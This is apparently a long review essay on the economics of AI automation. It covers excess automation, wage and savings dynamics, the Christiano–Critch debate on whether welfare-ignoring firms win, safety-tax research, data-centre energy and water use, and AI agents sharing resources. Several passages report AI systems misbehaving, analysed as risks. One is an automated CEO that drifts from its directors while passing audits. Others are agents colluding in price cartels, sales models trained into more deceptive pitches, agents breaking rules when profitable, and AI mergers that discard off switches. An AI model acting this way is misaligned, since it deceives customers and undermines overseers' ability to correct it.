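In the most competitive market, firms dismiss nearly 70% of their workers and make about the same profit as before. Competition here gives each firm less reason to protect the spending power that all of them depend on, whereas economists usually expect it to push firms towards what customers want.

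Better software can make this worse. If AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm automates even more because it expects to win customers from its rivals. But when every firm does this, market shares stay the same. Falling wages slow automation by reducing how much it saves. To remove the problem completely, though, wages would have to fall to the cost of the software, from 100 to 30 in the example.

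Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only one removes the excess automation:

| Policy | Effect on the excess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |
| Retraining | Reduces it | Dismissed workers find better pay and spend more |
| Shares in profits for workers | Reduces it | Workers spend some of the profit on the industry's products |
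| Agreements between firms | Little or none | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice is still the most profitable after tax |
| Universal basic income | None | The payment is the same whether or not a firm automates |

With ten firms and a loss of 35 in sales for each automated job, the right tax is 31.5 per job, the part of the loss that falls on the other nine firms. A tax that only halved the excess automation would still remove three quarters of the lost profit, because that loss grows with the square of the excess. If only one country taxed automation, it might drive automation abroad. Basic income protects living standards, but by raising demand it can attract more firms into the market, which can increase the excess.

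The policy results hold only within the model, which tests every policy against a single problem. The basic version assumes that software produces exactly as much as the workers it replaces, and that prices fall until everything sells. Buyers as a group therefore get as many goods as before, and the loss is in wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that when AI raises output, their measure understates what people gain from cheaper goods.

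Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be evidence that the trap is operating, since cheaper production normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, to AI.

### Whether the lost spending comes back

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht objects to the Citrini essay that money workers no longer earn goes to someone else. If workers' share of national income falls from 56% to 46%, the other ten points go to owners of capital, who spend some and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment such as data centres. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that higher productivity raises real incomes, and that very fast automation would push up the price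 of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. That would slow automation only while computing was scarce.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept much of Albrecht's point. In an economy without frictions, extra saving by owners lowers interest rates until somebody borrows the money and spends it. Demand then moves elsewhere, and there is no case for their tax. They think demand is really lost when interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or when dismissed workers can't borrow against future earnings. Their model doesn't include interest rates, so they argue for this part of their case without deriving it from the model.

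Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a model that does include them. Workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners save part of their income and value wealth for its own sake. If the central bank doesn't react to automation, spending falls, firms invest less, and the economy can enter a slump even as productivity rises. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Workers can gain even if their share of output falls. For example, if it falls from 60% to 50%, they are still better off if output grows by more than 20%. In the model's boom, workers are better off in the medium run.

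The central bank's task is difficult, though. Firms need less labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank faces inflation and a weak job market at the same time. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the bank can't deliver. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour to support workers' incomes and lower firms' costs. They think policy could determine whether the economy slumps or booms, and they don't predict a slump.

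Albrecht's objection is a strong argument against the prediction that total demand would collapse. It is a weaker argument that production will serve people, because investment is demand from firms. An economy that invests its savings in data centres can avoid a slump while households receive a shrinking share of its output. Whether households eventually benefit from the investment depends on what the data centres produce and who can afford to buy it.

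### Growth without workers' savings

Households also supply money for investment, so an economy that still needed their savings would have some reason to keep paying them. Edhan and Hellman examine when that reason disappears. They divide income into wages, income from physical capital such as buildings and machines, and income from "artificial labour", software and robots that do people's work but that somebody owns. The saving that doesn't come from wages is

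Sₑ = σ_K × Y_K + σ_Λ × Y_Λ

where Y_K is income from physical capital, Y_Λ is income from artificial labour, and each σ is the share of that income that its recipients save. Breakaway occurs when Sₑ is at least as large as T, the cost of maintaining the existing machines and software and automating further tasks at a set pace.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 50 goes to wages, 35 to physical capital and 15 to artificial labour. Owners save 40% of their income, or 20, and workers save 10% of theirs, or 5. If maintaining and extending automation costs 23, owners still need 3 from workers' savings. Now suppose more automation lowers output to 95 and wages to 30. Owners then receive 65 and save 26, so they can continue without workers' savings even if the cost has risen to 25.

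Output fell in this example, but automation could then pay for itself because more of the income went to owners. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen. This matters for the argument about markets because a process that makes the economy poorer can still fund its own growth. Breakaway may be temporary, since it lasts only if each further step of automation brings in enough new saving to cover its extra cost.

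Production can still serve people after breakaway. In the example, owners still spend 39 on themselves, and somebody still decides how much to save. Breakaway can also happen without full automation or falling wages. If physical capital earns 35% of income, as in the example, adding artificial labour lowers total wages when the elasticity of substitution between human work and software is above about 2.9, and raises them when it is below. An elasticity of 2.9 means that when human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to software, firms increase the ratio of software to human work by 2.9%.

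A job may also survive after software can do most of its tasks, because the firm needs a person until it can automate every essential one. If each job has ten essential tasks, picked independently, and software can do 90% of all tasks, about 65% of jobs still need a person. When software can do 99% of tasks, fewer than 10% of jobs do. The people in the remaining jobs could earn more and more while total wages approached zero, so their rising pay would be poor evidence that people in general were doing well.

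Breakaway removes one reason for the economy to keep paying wages, but it doesn't determine what happens to the income of someone who owns no capital. If total wages collapse, that person has to rely on family, charity or the state. Without money from any of these, they have no influence on what firms make. Edhan and Hellman's model doesn't show how many people would be in this position, because it tracks whether income comes from work or from machines, not who receives it. That depends on how ownership is distributed. The same breakaway could support most households if they held shares through pension funds, or very few if a small group owned nearly everything.

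Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a related conclusion about an economy in which AI does most work. When automation is cheap enough, replacing every worker maximises total profit, so there is no excess automation for their tax on automated jobs to correct. The remaining problem is that workers have lost their income. They then favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits, though neither policy could prevent excess automation earlier. Firms would gain some sales from the basic income, but no firm has a reason to fund it alone. If people spend half of what they receive on an industry's products and ten firms share the sales equally, a firm that gives away a euro gets five cents back in sales.

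## Would firms that ignore human welfare outcompete firms that respect it?

Owners can insist that their firms treat people well, but this protects people only if those firms stay in business. If firms that ignore human welfare grow faster, they could end up with most of the economy, whatever other owners want. Much therefore depends on how large an advantage firms gain by ignoring welfare. Critch debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in 2021 in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

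### What a faithful firm gives up

Christiano could not see why the firms in the production web would stop benefiting their owners. A firm whose software faithfully serves its shareholders can automate as fully as any other, trade with the same partners and produce just as efficiently. Competition may push it to invest heavily, but does not determine what happens to the proceeds. He asked which decision would force a faithful automated chief executive to choose between staying competitive and serving the shareholders. He also asked why software that could build factories would not work just as hard to secure food and oxygen if they were running short.

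His own explanation was that the firms in the story had failed at the familiar task of getting one AI system to do what one owner wants, which researchers call single-single alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read the stories the same way. On this view, ignoring people is not an advantage in itself. It helps a firm only if software that does what its owner wants costs more or works less well than software that doesn't, because a careless firm can then save money by accepting the less reliable kind.

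Another participant pointed out that raising the share price may not serve even shareholders, let alone everyone else. Someone can own shares in a company that pollutes the air she breathes, and lose more from the pollution than she gains from the shares. She may also own shares in a competitor that the company ruins. Software that took all her interests into account would protect them, but people who own no shares would still depend on the goodwill of those who do.

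### How fast heavy savers take over

Even if everybody's software is faithful, a ruthless firm has the advantage that it can reinvest all its income, while people spend some of theirs on living. Christiano thought this advantage worked very slowly. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of their income while the average was 99%, their share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

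The fall is smaller if growth is proportional to the saving rate. Suppose others save a fraction S of their income and grow G-fold. Someone who saves a fraction s then keeps this much of a small starting share:

G^(s/S − 1)

With Christiano's figures, this is 10,000^(95/99 − 1), or about 69%. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

But his conclusion depends on the two saving rates being close. Christiano mentioned that people worldwide save only about 25% of their income, while a firm that sought only power might save nearly all of its income. The table shows how much of their starting share people keep if everyone else saves everything.

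| What people save | Share kept after others grow tenfold | Share kept after others grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of income | 89% | 63% |
| 50% of income | 32% | 1% |
| 25% of income | 18% | 0.1% |
| 25% at first, then everything above their original spending | 33% | 25% |

People who always save 25% lose almost all of their share, though they still become ten times richer. Whether that is enough depends on the price of things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rises 10,000-fold, ten times the money buys a thousandth as much land, so people who already own some would do much better than people who have to buy or rent it.

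People who hold their spending at its original level do far better than people who spend a fixed fraction. If they start with an income of 100 and spend 75, they can keep living as they do now without ever spending more. Their saving rate climbs towards 100% as they grow richer, and they keep at least a quarter of their starting share however large the economy becomes. This is close to Christiano's main point, that keeping people safe and comfortable takes very little of a rich economy's output. But nine tenths of their loss comes while the economy grows its first tenfold, when ordinary living costs are still a large part of income, and these early years are also the ones that worried Critch.

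Taxes can offset the difference. A tax of about 4% on the income of people who save 99% would slow their growth to that of people who save 95%, even if the government wasted the money. Closing the gap between people who save 100% and people who save 25% would take a 60% tax, if the two groups start equally rich and the revenue goes to the low savers, who save a quarter of it. Christiano argued that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than his original example requires. He accepted that countries with low taxes might gradually win out, but thought this would be slower still, and that losses of property in war would matter much more.

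Christiano's argument concerns how owners use their profits, and it is weaker for costs that a firm has to pay before it makes a profit. A dividend that feeds a shareholder's family doesn't raise the price of the firm's product, but a filter on the factory chimney does. Suppose two firms make identical bricks, one for €1.00 and the other for €1.01 because it filters its smoke. If customers buy whichever brick is cheapest, the firm without a filter can charge €1.005 and take every customer. This 1% difference in costs can close the cleaner firm within months, whereas a 1% difference in saving would take generations to matter. A law requiring filters at both factories would remove the advantage and raise the price of bricks by about 1%.

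### Steps too small to stop

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought firms could still get ahead early on by neglecting them. He illustrated this with two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to favour efficiency over everything else. Each change is too small to make the leaders of A and B meet and agree on limits. The subculture makes A more productive, for instance by creating fully automated companies, until A threatens to dominate B. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one so that it can keep up with A.

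Critch also described a version with a single company, whose automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board eventually tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does, and Critch noted that antitrust law makes it harder for them to agree on this. Each part of the economy follows its owners' wishes closely enough that they let it continue, while the economy as a whole moves away from what any of them want.

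Speed makes small advantages harder to control. A firm that gains 1% on its rivals with each round of decisions doubles in size relative to them in 70 rounds. That takes 70 years if managers revise their plans annually, but less than a year and a half if software revises them weekly.

Christiano disputed that the chief executive in this story was nearly faithful. He considered software that keeps directors content while drifting from what they really want a standard example of misalignment. He also saw a tension with Critch's earlier argument that companies care about almost nothing but reliability when they decide whether to use a technology. In the stories, companies knowingly adopt less faithful systems because those systems are more capable. Critch answered that companies want enough reliability to stay ahead of their competitors, which may be much less than humanity needs.

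Another participant gave an example of two systems that do great harm even though each gives 90% of its weight to human welfare and only 10% to its own control of resources. To put numbers on this, suppose that seizing resources raises a system's own control by 10, lowers its rival's by 10 and lowers human welfare by 1. The table shows the resulting change in one system's score.

| | Rival holds back | Rival seizes resources |
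|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1.9 |
| Seize resources | +0.1 | −1.8 |

Each system scores higher by seizing resources, whatever its rival does. If both seize them, neither gains any control, human welfare falls by 2, and both end up worse off by their own standards. The participant who raised the example doubted it would apply to a system designed to do what people would approve of, since people would not approve of seizing resources in this way. A system too bad at bargaining to avoid this outcome might also be bad at acquiring resources.

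Kosoy and others asked why faithful systems wouldn't solve the problem themselves. If an automated chief executive could see where competition was leading, it could tell its board and propose a deal to other companies. Carl Shulman, another participant, applied the same reasoning to governments. The United States, its allies and China produce a large part of the world's output, govern the leading companies, and are few enough to negotiate. They could also bear heavy safety costs and stay ahead of smaller countries. Like Davidson, Shulman expected leaders to act if honest AI advisers warned them that everyone would otherwise die. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

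Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out. Shulman's argument also depends on the danger being obvious. Those governments would have much less reason to cooperate against a slow loss of influence with no extinction in sight.

### Whether shared values help firms cooperate

Christiano kept asking why firms that sought only power or output would initially gain ground, since other firms would copy them only after they had done so. Critch thought part of the answer was that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed values, an idea from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI.

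*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compared two ways companies can cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because one side knows more than the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers serve the owners. Two AI systems might merge more easily by creating a third that pursued the goals of both.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) extended the argument to the size of firms. Human companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every worker were an AI system with the chief executive's goals, most of the costs of conflicting aims would disappear, and a company could keep growing. Dai suggested that a country might put all its productive resources under one such system and outcompete countries that refused.

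One of the gains comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes an engine for 2 and another turns it into a boat at no further cost, and customers buy 10 − p boats at a price of p. If each company sets the price that maximises its own profit, the engine sells for 6 and the boat for 8. The companies sell two boats and make a combined profit of 12. A merged company would charge 6 for a boat, sell four and make a profit of 16.

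Christiano said that monopolies in the production web would charge one another whatever was most profitable. Critch replied that companies with fast, skilful negotiators might agree on lower prices without merging. The example supports Critch, because the firms have an extra 4 in profit to share. But customers gain too, since a boat now costs 6 instead of 8. Better coordination between firms can therefore help people, whereas Critch needed a case in which it harmed the firms' own owners.

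Christiano asked for an example of this. He said that if the United States and China both make widgets, an American firm that sells its methods to Chinese firms will outcompete one that gives them away, and selling them also benefits America. He saw no reason why the two widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries do. Critch answered that the parts of each company best at bargaining would be the fastest and simplest, and therefore less devoted to human interests, but he did not give the kind of example Christiano had asked for.

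The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena are a partial example. Rival agents cooperated against their customers, but each agent also increased its own balance while the cartel lasted.

Dai's argument also doesn't show that the winning values would be hostile to people. The workers in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* share the aims of a human chief executive. If those aims included clean air and good wages, the company would coordinate just as well. The danger is that simpler values are easier to share, and output is simpler than human welfare.

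Another of Dai's posts, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that an AI system that lets people shut it down could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the merged system would have to either keep the off switch or lose it. A firm that insisted on the switch might then miss out on valuable partnerships and lose to firms that didn't. This is speculative, since it assumes that AI systems will be able to combine their goals reliably. Firms could also still cooperate by contract.

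### What would settle the disagreement

Despite their long argument, Christiano and Critch agreed on several points. They expected competition to push firms towards heavy investment, and thought that better alignment and better cooperation would each help. Neither expected a faithful AI system to automatically be a good negotiator. Christiano also conceded that companies might be satisfied with unfaithful systems that pleased the board and passed every audit people could understand, so commercial pressure alone might not make AI safe enough. This is close to Critch's complaint that owners set too low a standard for what they allow to continue.

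Critch and Christiano disagreed mainly about where extra research would do most good. Critch said he would favour more work on alignment if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano thought the companies might try and fail. He asked for a specific mechanism by which firms devoted to production would overcome their owners, or a specific trade-off that would stop a faithful firm from responding to its shareholders. Critch asked his critics to point to a decision in his stories that showed a single system badly misaligned with its owner.

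A third participant suggested looking at how much work it takes to keep a system faithful, which is easier to measure. If a few people can correct an automated chief executive in a couple of days, a board gains little by skipping that work, and the software was probably only slightly misaligned to begin with. If correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training, careful firms have much more work to do than careless ones, and Christiano's description of the software as misaligned from the start is more convincing.

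### What careful conduct costs so far

Researchers have started to measure one such cost in language models, the ability that a model loses when its developers train it to be safe. They call it the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as

tax = R₀ − R₁

where R₀ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and R₁ its performance afterwards. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero. A model that solved 80% of a set of problems before the training and 76% after it has paid a tax of 4 points.

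Safety training sometimes weakens reasoning, according to the research that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews. Developers can reduce the loss, for example by leaving unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and finds that changes to the training data eliminated the loss of capability between one generation and the next. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the loss as partly recoverable and reports that some safety training makes a model more capable. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

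These results favour Christiano's view, because a tax that better methods can remove gives careless firms only a temporary advantage. But a firm still has to adopt those methods. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats difficulty of use as a drawback of a safety technique, along with any lost ability, and expects developers to choose techniques with little of either. Its own technique adds synthetic text to the model's training data, needs no new algorithm and barely affects general ability. The measurements also cover only the model, so they leave out the directors' time and the filter on the chimney.

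A firm can change how lawfully its agents behave by choosing a different model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models under identical regulations and found that they complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Some obeyed a rule however it was phrased, while others obeyed only if breaking it looked unprofitable. Stating a fine encouraged agents to treat it as the price of breaking the rule. Messages from employees could make obedient agents break rules and disobedient ones follow them. Firms can therefore choose a model that breaks rules under pressure as easily as one that behaves better, and the comparison doesn't show which choice would earn more.

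Vending-Bench offers some evidence on earnings, since GPT-5.5 beat a less honest rival there. The sales experiment by El and Zou allows a rough estimate of how much honesty would reduce sales. Their summary reports a gain in sales alongside a rise in deception, but the two figures come from different ways of training the Llama model. The method behind the 14.0% rise in deception increased the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the model trained with it won 55.9% of contests against the untrained model.

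If a firm discarded all of those misleading pitches and lost every sale they would have won, it would still win at least 53.3% of contests. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the deception that El and Zou's checks detected. Their other results are also mixed. Llama gained more engagement on social media while its disinformation fell by 29%, and one version of Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but gained almost no sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they did not buy or use the products. A firm could lose sales if customers later discovered a false claim, though a claim they never discovered could be worth more than these figures suggest.

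## What would automated firms do to land, water, energy and climate?

The environment is the clearest case of something that people need and a firm's metric leaves out. A firm's accounts record the fuel it buys, but they omit clean air and a stable climate unless a law or a price puts them there. Customers can shop elsewhere when they discover that a seller lied, but that option doesn't help people who breathe a factory's smoke and never bought its product.

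### When cheaper production does more harm

Suppose a firm can sell as much as it likes at a price of 10. Its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, is 2 + q when it makes q units. The firm expands until its marginal cost equals the price, at 8 units, and makes a profit of 32. Automation then lowers the marginal cost to q, so the firm expands to 10 units and its profit rises to 50.

Production also causes pollution that the firm doesn't pay for. Buyers pay 10 both before and after automation, so net welfare in this example is the firm's profit minus the damage.

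| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 8 | 10 |
| Profit | 32 | 50 |
| Net welfare if damage is 4 per unit | 0 | 10 |
| Net welfare if damage is 0.6 × q² | −6.4 | −10 |

Automation helps if each unit of output does the same damage, worth 4. It makes matters worse if total damage is 0.6 × q², where q is output, because doubling output then quadruples the damage. Waste in a river can work this way, because the water dilutes the first few tonnes but the fish die once there is too much waste.

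Of the additional 18 in profit, 16 comes from making the original 8 units more cheaply and only 2 from selling two more. A firm that counts only profit makes those two extra units, although they do damage worth 8 in the first case and 21.6 in the second. In both cases people would be better off if the firm automated and kept making 8 units, since net welfare would then be 16 in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

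A human owner who cared only about profit would do the same. Automation changes the result here by making production cheaper. In a real firm, it might also remove employees who would have objected to the pollution.

### Electricity and emissions today

Automated firms are still too few and too small for anyone to measure their effect on the environment. The closest figures are for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and also handle email, films and bank records. These figures include computing for firms with only human managers, such as an ordinary bank, and leave out damage done outside data centres. An automated brickworks, for example, would do most of its damage through its kiln.

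Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to *Energy demand from AI* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, puts 2025 use at 485 TWh, up 17%, and reports that consumption by centres built for AI rose by 50%. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world electricity. By November 2026, the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

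The agency expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035. That would be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation, and less than 1% of the carbon dioxide that the world now releases from fossil fuels.

The IEA says that tasks such as running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Suppose a text query takes 0.3 watt-hours and an agent's task takes a thousand times that. Software that managed a small firm through a hundred such tasks a day would use roughly 30 kilowatt-hours daily, about as much as an American home. In most businesses, the vans, ovens and heating would use far more energy than the software.

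Data centres' power supply shows how a firm can damage the climate without meaning to. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) describes technology companies as the largest corporate buyers of renewable power. But connecting to the grid is slow, so American developers are also planning gas power stations on their own sites. The IEA expects these to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030. A reliable on-site supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, but developers hope it will let the centre open and start earning sooner.

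### Who pays for the extra power

New demand for electricity can lower everyone's bills, because a grid costs about the same to maintain however much power people use. If maintenance costs 100 a year and customers use 100 units, they pay 1 per unit towards it. If data centres add another 25 units, the charge falls to 0.80.

Data centres seem to have lowered household electricity prices in the United States for a decade. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which could skew a simple comparison of places with and without data centres. The researchers therefore looked for differences in data-centre growth that were unrelated to expected prices. A separate study by Lawrence Berkeley National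 Laboratory and the Brattle Group, summarised in *AI for AI* (2026), found that real prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest.

Both findings come from years when many grids had spare capacity, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* warns that supply constraints could reverse the effect. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest American grid, may already have reached that point. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a later year. Its independent market monitor attributes 9% of the wholesale price of electricity in the first seven months of 2026 to existing and forecast data centres, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour.

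In the December 2025 auction, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost, and $6.2 billion of that came from centres that developers had not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If some of those centres never open, customers will have paid to prepare for demand that didn't arrive. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), by New Jersey's utility regulator, examines why supply has not kept up. It reports that PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, while obstacles outside the market slow the construction of new power stations.

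In Texas, for example, policy strongly affects how much data centres raise household electricity costs. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), Zhou, Xia and colleagues modelled 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, the projects would add 1.64 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour for households, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. If developers can build gas power stations near the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, but the power stations would add emissions. If data centres pay no share of the transmission costs, the increase rises to 1.87 cents.

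Smoke only harms people, whereas a higher power price also moves money to whoever owns the power stations. Economists usually treat such a price rise as a useful signal to build more capacity, but a household that can't afford the new price is worse off even if the market is efficient. This is a small, early form of what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for what they need. So far the increase is a few dollars a month.

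### Would farmland, water and oxygen run out?

The production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* ends with farmland, drinking water and oxygen running out, but Critch gives no quantities. Simple arithmetic shows how large an automated economy would have to become to exhaust each resource, and the size differs between them.

Data centres may use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. If solar panels on farmland supplied all of it, at an average output of 10 watts per square metre, which is typical of a solar farm, they would cover about 11,000 square kilometres. That is 0.08% of the world's arable land, which totals about 14 million square kilometres. If the area under panels then grew by 3% a year, it would cover all the arable land in about 240 years. At 17% a year, the rate at which data centres' electricity use grew in 2025, this would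 take about 46 years.

Firms would have little reason to cover all farmland with solar panels, since panels also work in deserts and on roofs. But competition for land would raise food prices before farmland ran out. If a field earns €300 a hectare growing wheat and a power company offers €1,000, many owners will stop growing wheat. Bread then becomes more expensive, until wheat pays as well as panels on the remaining fields. Well-paid customers can afford that, but someone without an income can't, even if plenty of farmland is left. Location matters too, because land near cities has many other uses. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres being built in the United States, of which 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

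Fresh water is harder to use up, because rain replaces it. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it used. Data centres using 950 TWh a year would therefore need 1.4 cubic kilometres of water, less than 0.04% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres that people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year. This leaves out the water that power stations use, which can be a larger amount.

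Global water totals can hide severe local shortages. A large data centre can strain a town's supply in a dry summer, even if water is plentiful elsewhere. In February 2026, residents of Johor in Malaysia, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, protested about the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Firms can also pump ancient groundwater faster than rain refills it, as farms already do in many dry regions.

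With enough energy, though, people can make fresh water from the sea. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, 950 TWh would desalinate roughly 90 litres a day for everyone on Earth, not counting the energy needed to pump it inland. People would therefore go permanently thirsty only if firms took the energy as well, or if people were too poor to buy any.

Oxygen shows best how much depends on growth. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses about 40 billion tonnes a year. Plants produce far more than that, but living and decaying things use almost all of it again. At the present rate, fuel burning would take 30,000 years to exhaust the stock. If use grows by a fraction g each year and the stock would last R years at the present rate, it lasts

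n = ln(1 + gR) / ln(1 + g)

years. Losing a third of the oxygen would make the air at sea level about as poor in oxygen as the air in La Paz, Bolivia, where people live at 3,600 metres.

| Growth in oxygen use | A third gone | All gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 years | 30,000 years |
| 3% a year | 190 years | 230 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 15 years |

If oxygen consumption doubled every year, the size of the stock would hardly matter, because twice as much oxygen would last just one more year. Suffocation within decades would require very fast growth to continue, but the enormous stock is a reason to dismiss the danger only if growth is slow.

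Other limits would stop such growth first. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use well under 1% of the oxygen, so firms would need something else to burn. Carbon dioxide would also become a problem much sooner, because burning enough fuel to use 1% of the oxygen would produce about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as the air now holds. Heat is another limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would match that sunlight in less than 13 years. Both people and computers would overheat, so firms would have their own reason to slow down.

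These calculations make Critch's list of resources look weaker than his general argument. Growth fast enough to remove the oxygen would overheat the planet first, and high prices would deprive poor people of land and water long before either ran out. Climate change and unaffordable food are more immediate dangers, and both could arise while firms still need human customers.

### AI agents that share a resource

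Even a firm that depends on a shared resource may help to ruin it, because the firm gets the whole benefit of what it takes but bears only part of the loss. People who share fisheries and pastures have often solved this problem by making their own rules. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the same.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. They can take 10 tonnes each, or 50 in total, every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow back to 40, and the third catch empties the lake. The agents can talk to one another after every catch. In other versions, they graze sheep on a shared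 pasture or own factories that pollute a shared river.

The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the models never did. Several emptied the lake in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tonnes of fish when it could have caught 120 over the year. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Greed alone can't explain them, because a selfish agent that planned ahead would have left some fish. Letting the agents talk made the resource last longer, and so did asking them what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

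Piatti and colleagues also took a group that had spent three months together and added a newcomer that sought only its own profit. The resource then lasted in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, but the risk is realistic because one new competitor can upset an arrangement that existing firms respect.

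Those models are now old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a similar fishery, where each agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, the fishery and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. This rose to 85% when the agents could also write laws in computer code and vote on them. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, the figures were 20% without laws and 25% with them. Agents often proposed expelling a member so that the others could survive, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals that named who would go. Laws seemed to help a little when fish were plentiful, but even that difference is small enough to be chance.

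Scarcity had a similar effect on a shared supply of electricity. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refilled fastest when partly full. Each agent had to keep its own power on and could not communicate with the others. The agents preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve below its fastest-refilling level within five to seven rounds, and their own service later suffered.

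Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that even agents that cared only about their own supply, and valued each round 5% less than the one before, should have preserved the reserve. The real agents behaved as though they valued the future less than that. A longer planning horizon could therefore reduce some of a firm's environmental damage without changing its aims, but only if the firm itself depends on the resource.

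In other experiments, agents wasted a resource by failing to agree on how to use it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study ran five models through 77 scenarios in four settings, which were computing budgets, software releases, clinic appointments and group bookings. In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved in that setting.

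| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

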